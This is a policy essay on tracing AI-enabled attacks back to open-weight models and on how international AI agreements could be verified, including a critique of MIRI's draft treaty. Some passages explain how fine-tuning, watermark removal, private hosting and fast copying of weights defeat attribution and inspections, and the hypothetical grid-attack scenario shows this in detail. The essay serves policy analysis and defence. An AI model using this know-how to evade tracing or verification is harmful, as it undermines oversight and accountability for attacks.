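Restoring a filed-off serial number resembles running a lineage test on seized weights, because both look for traces that survived an alteration. The lineage test may well be more reliable. Zhu and colleagues missed none of the related models in their study, though the people who modified those models were not trying to defeat the test. But a restored number is more useful, because it can lead to a single sale, while a lineage test leads to a base model that millions of people may have downloaded.

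Download records are a poor substitute for dealers' records. A gun dealer must check the buyer's identity, keep the form for decades and answer ATF trace requests within a day. A model-sharing site may have only the downloader's network address and can choose how long to keep it. The typical traced gun takes nearly three years to recover. If the model used in an AI attack took as long, many of the cloud and download records would be gone.

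Home-made guns are like models released without a watermark. In both cases, the law requires marking once the product reaches a regulated business. An American dealer who takes a home-made gun into stock has to number it, and a company that builds a chatbot for Europeans on unmarked weights has to mark the chatbot's output. Neither rule applies to someone who makes a gun or downloads a model and keeps it at home.

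### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that copying a model takes almost no money or effort. Each home-made gun takes parts and work, which is probably one reason such guns are still a small share of traced crime guns. Once one person removes a model's watermark, everyone else can download the unmarked copy. The low rate of obliterated serial numbers is therefore less reassuring for AI. Most gun criminals do not file off the number, but an attacker could get an unmarked model without any effort, or even without knowing that it once had a mark.

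A gun owner will usually notice that a gun is missing and may report it, and investigators can later use the report to explain how the gun reached a criminal. But the owner of a private model may never find out that someone copied it, because the original stays in place.

The law can punish people for having a gun with its serial number removed partly because people rarely have an innocent reason to remove one. Fine-tuning a model is ordinary and useful, but it can weaken a watermark by accident. A law that treated every model with a missing watermark like a gun with an obliterated serial number would punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

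A serial-number trace begins with the gun, but the victim of a phishing attack has only the letter, which is more like a cartridge case left at a shooting. Guns leave small marks on the cases they eject, and ATF runs a national network that compares images of these marks. In the 2025 fiscal year, the network produced 193,269 leads, or possible links between shootings, and 3,849 hits, which examiners had confirmed under a microscope. These matches can show that someone fired the same gun at two crimes, even if police have never found the gun. A model's writing style could perhaps link two phishing letters in a similar way, but the link would be weaker because many unrelated people use the same model. TechSpot mentions research into whether 3D printers leave marks that could help trace the guns they make. Such marks would come closer to identifying a single machine than current model fingerprints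 do.

### What a mark needs behind it

A serial number is of little use without records. Between 2000 and 2021, ATF could not complete 457,958 traces because the guns dated from before the 1968 act. Many older guns have readable serial numbers, but the law had not required the trade to keep records connecting those numbers to buyers. Records also don't help trace a home-made gun that has no number to look up. The system works as well as it does because most guns have both a number and records, and because dealers answer ATF's requests.

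This evidence supports putting durable watermarks in open-weight models to identify the model, but it does not show that the watermarks would identify users. Tracing users would also require download sites to check and record who received each copy, and investigators would still lose track of a copy when someone passed it on. Companies that host models are better placed to provide these records because they have an account for each customer.

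## What an international agreement can still rest on attribution

An agreement on AI could ban certain uses, limit which weights developers may publish, make companies keep and share records, or oblige states to answer each other's trace requests. A state that alleges a breach needs different proof for each. Open weights make it much harder to prove a banned use, but hardly any harder to prove that someone published a forbidden model.

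### The proof that each clause needs

To prove that a rival broke a ban on a particular use of AI, a state has to show what happened, that AI was used to do it and who was responsible. If the attackers used a hosted model, one provider's log can help to show all three. If they ran the model themselves, the state has to rely on the victim's records, the attackers' servers and any machines the police seize.

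States can write an agreement so that nobody has to prove AI was involved, for example by banning every attack on a power grid, whatever tool the attacker uses. A group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm of roughly this kind in 2015.

A ban that mentions AI makes more sense when using AI is itself the danger. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Probably only the military's own records would show whether an officer or a program had ordered a strike, so tracing a model's output would not help.

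A breach of a limit on releasing weights is much easier to prove, because publication is visible and anyone can download the model and test it. The developer might still say that a thief leaked the weights. A lineage test could show that the public weights came from the developer's private ones, but not who released them. The model may also be more capable than the developer's tests suggested. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements after release can take a model well beyond what the first safety evaluations found, so the agreement would have to specify the tests and whether they include fine-tuning.

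Inspectors could check whether hosts keep the required records by opening an account, sending known prompts and asking for the log some months later. This duty would not apply to people who run open-weight models privately, and open weights also increase the number of companies that have to comply. It would still cover all hosted use and could cover rented hardware too.

A state can easily prove that another state ignored its trace request, but it will struggle to prove that an answer was false. When the attackers ran an open-weight model privately, the answer "we have no record" may well be true, and the requesting state cannot easily tell whether it is. That state has reason to doubt the answer if other evidence, such as network traffic, shows that the prompts went through a host with a duty to keep logs.

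States would also need somewhere to send such requests. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes a September agreement between the two countries to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, a related "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The channel could carry trace requests, but neither report mentions a promise to search company logs. An agreement could add a deadline. It could also require states to explain refusals, as the International Tracing Instrument does for guns.

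### How existing proposals treat open weights

Most draft treaties try to control the training of models rather than their release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals and found that most regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium this way. Such a cap can be enforced without tracing a model's output.

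But developers can make a model more capable without exceeding the cap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists fine-tuning, distillation, enlarging an existing model and using more computation when the model runs as ways to do this. Published weights give anyone a strong model to start from.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

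- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who plans a training run of more than 10²² operations must report it and get approval.
- Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or with more than 1,280 GB of processor memory, must be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

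None of the draft's fifteen articles bans publishing weights as such. The draft instead relies on the training cap to prevent dangerous new models from being created. An appendix recommends working with China to "establish open-model-weight and evaluation standards related to CBRN risks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

The agreement would largely leave existing copies uncontrolled. Scher and colleagues write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using" models already released, but they think states could prevent large modifications. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would therefore forbid training such models in future, but everyone who had already downloaded one could keep running it.

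Fine-tuning for an attack would also fall far below the limits. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. An attacker who fine-tuned Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on 100 million tokens, or about 750 novels' worth of text, would need

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is less than 1% of the amount that the attacker would have to report.

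The memory limit is more useful for tracing. K3's weights take up at least 1,400 GB, so running the model entirely on data-centre processors would require a declared facility. But a smaller model would fit on undeclared hardware, and K3 could run slowly on an undeclared machine with ordinary memory. Inspectors at declared facilities would also mainly look for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They concede that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, states would have to control its use too, with more invasive measures.

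Under the draft, a state may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The inspected country has 24 hours to grant access and does not have to accept more than 20 a year. However, each inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, instead lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The draft is stricter about ordinary complaints, requiring the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

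MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines how states might work towards this agreement in stages, starting with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The full draft calls the pledge "No First Use" and lists power grids among the protected targets. Two rival states may agree to this pledge more readily than to any other, but a breach would be among the hardest to prove. Under that wording, an accused state could also say it was responding to an earlier attack.

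Other proposals deal with only part of the problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale development and deployment. Those rules would mostly miss a single model on a few private machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that verification will be much easier if only the most capable systems are of concern. But once an open model can carry out attacks on power grids, older systems become a concern too.

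### An attack on a power grid

Suppose that in January closed models become able to break into a power grid's control systems, and that states have agreed not to use AI for this. A year later, hackers cut off power to a large city. By then, open-weight models have had the same ability for about six months. The hackers fine-tuned one on manuals for substation equipment and ran it on rented servers abroad. The victim suspects a neighbouring state.

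Within a week, engineers and security companies can probably establish which systems the hackers entered and which commands cut the power. They may also have good reason to think AI agents did much of the work, for example if several parts of the network received well-chosen commands every second for hours. But they could hardly tell which model the agents used, because most of the output is commands and code, which carry little of a model's style, and fine-tuning may have weakened any watermark. Dream could not name the model used in the Taiwan intrusion even though it had the attackers' own files.

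In the same week, the victim can ask the closed providers to search their logs. Suppose investigators start out thinking it equally likely that the hackers used a closed model and an open one. If the providers would find such a campaign 90% of the time and find nothing, the probability of a closed model falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If providers would find it only half the time, the probability falls only to 33%. They should be more likely to find it with exact times and recovered commands than with a vague description, so a quick and detailed request is worth the effort. Even a reliable search, though, would show only that the model was probably an open one, not whose it was.

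The next stage depends on the companies that rented out the servers. Their records could show who paid, when the machines ran and where the operator logged in from. This would give investigators a suspect, but the customer might be another victim whose account was hijacked. If the host preserves the disk before the rental ends, investigators may also get the weights and the agents' logs. If the hackers owned the hardware, investigators would get only the records of any relays the hackers used.

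A seizure could settle most of the technical questions. A lineage test could identify the base model with a negligible risk of a chance match, and finding manuals for the damaged substations among the fine-tuning examples would show planning. The strongest evidence would be an agent's log whose commands and times matched the grid operator's records, because it would connect the model to the attack, which a lineage test alone cannot do.

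| Claim | Within a week | After hosts cooperate | After a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers caused the blackout | High confidence | High | High |
| AI agents did much of the work | Moderate | Moderate, or high with a preserved disk | High if logs survive |
| The model was open-weight and self-hosted | Low to moderate | Moderate, or high with a preserved disk | High if logs survive |
| It derived from a particular base model | Low | Low, or high with a preserved disk | Very high, if the weights survive |
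| A particular person or group ran it | Low | Moderate | High |
| The neighbouring state ordered the attack | Low | Low | Depends on messages, payments and witnesses |

These ratings are judgements, not measured rates, and most would be lower against a careful attacker. The last row matters most for the agreement, but identifying the model provides almost no evidence for it. Chinese hackers might use an American open model, or the reverse, so the base model's country of origin is hardly evidence of the attacker's nationality. A victim state would probably need evidence about contractors and their clients, as in the QScan case, and the neighbour is unlikely to let foreign police seize a computer from one of its ministries.

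Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that great powers would comply mainly because a violation would harm their reputation. Whether the threat of exposure would deter a state is a separate question from whether the victim could prove its case.

### What the remedies would cost

States could ban releasing the weights of models above a capability threshold, so that a developer would have to keep a model private if it could, for example, attack industrial control systems. As long as developers complied, such an attack would suggest that the attacker had used a hosted model or stolen weights. However, the ban would also deny researchers and defenders access to the weights.

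A threshold also works badly if only some developers observe it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical biological know-how, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But people could already download models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that scored about the same, so keeping gpt-oss-120b private would have done little to restrict access to that know-how.

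Staged release is a milder remedy. The developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues favour this because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before the release becomes permanent. It also gives investigators a longer period in which the model's use may be logged.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a version in which selected defenders get the model early. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute model and before the public release. Commey assumes that each side's waiting time is random, with a constant chance of success at every moment. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of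 a head start is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, attackers need about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95). If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4), a six-month window gives them a 74% chance of a head start, and a three-month window gives them 57%. A two-week window, about as long as Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, gives them only 14%. A longer window leaves everyone outside the selected group unprotected for longer, and the developer loses some of the advantage of releasing first.

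Watermarking a model before release takes a few hours of computing and slightly lowers the model's quality. It would probably have achieved little in the power-grid case, because the hackers had fine-tuned the model and used it mostly to write commands. It is more promising against propaganda campaigns that produce many long texts. An agreement should treat a watermark match as grounds for a trace request, not as proof of a breach, because a model distilled from a watermarked one can carry the same watermark.

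A duty on hosts to keep records would help in more cases, whichever model the attackers used. The BOSSAI case suggests a year would be a more useful minimum than six months. Customers' prompts are far more sensitive than their names and rental dates, and a large store of prompts would attract hackers. States could require hosts to keep identities and dates for a year but prompts for a shorter time, unless someone asks the host to preserve them. Small hosts would feel the cost most, and some customers would move to private hardware to avoid the record-keeping.

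Download sites could keep records too. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that developers vet users and have them sign terms before they get the weights. The resulting list would cover only the first recipients.

Inspection rights with lineage tests would produce the strongest evidence of a model's origin, but the 24-hour period in MIRI's draft works much better for chips than for weights. At one gigabyte per second, someone could copy K3's 1.5 TB to another drive in 25 minutes and then wipe the original. The draft lets officials watch the site during the 24 hours and search anyone who leaves, but neither measure would reveal a deletion or a transfer over the network. If declared facilities had to keep a tamper-resistant list of the hash of every model they loaded, inspectors could notice that a model was missing, although they would have no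 weights to test.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes building checks into the hardware, with chips that can attest to the work they do and an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate. This could eventually supply some of the records that private use now lacks. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that would withstand a competent state, and existing chips would still work without them. Gomes also acknowledges that such monitoring raises problems for civil liberties.

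### Objections from openness, competition and sovereignty

For many countries, open weights are the only realistic way to have AI that a foreign company cannot change or switch off. Gomes cites a finding that 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of those offer the processors used for AI. Gomes argues that if rich countries restricted open models, people elsewhere would depend more on foreign providers or turn to informal channels that nobody can audit. A narrow threshold would answer part of this objection, since a hospital or a school does not need a model that can attack a power grid. But the same ability may help a small utility find flaws in its own network.

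Commey models this concern precisely. If attackers find substitutes for a restricted capability faster than defenders do, the restriction gives attackers more time with it. In the baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything, because a release also gives the capability to many casual criminals who would never have found a substitute. Each of the four release policies in the study is best under some assumptions.

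Some object that a country that restricts its own developers will lose users to foreign competitors. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. The objection is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds both the United States and China. Stoica also shares the worry about leaving AI to a few companies, and an agreement that relied on those companies' logs would probably strengthen their position.

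Governments show little sign of wanting to restrict open weights. In July 2026, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase could allow for testing before release, but it does not commit anyone to withholding a model.

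States may also refuse inspections that expose military or commercial secrets. Finke puts preserving sovereignty above verifiability when weighing the conditions under which an agreement might relax its limits. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by running a lineage test on site and taking away only the result. A right to withdraw may make states more willing to join. Finke recommends four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues ask for twelve, during which the departing state has to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

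### Why no remedy recalls published weights

A state that leaves the agreement can hand over its chips, but a published model can't be recalled. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* makes the same point about weights that leak in a security breach. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded three million times a month. If each download produced one copy and a recall destroyed 99.9% of them, 3,000 copies from a single month would remain, and any one of them would be enough to start sharing the model again.

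States could order hosts and download sites to drop a dangerous model. This would stop much casual use, but not an attacker who already had the file. States could also ban private possession, but to enforce the ban they would have to search disks worldwide, and a search by hash would miss every modified copy.

An agreement made after a model's weights are released can still govern which companies serve the model and how much anyone trains it further. It can do very little about copies on private disks, which will keep the capabilities they have now. To reduce the danger from those copies, states have to repair the systems that the model can attack.
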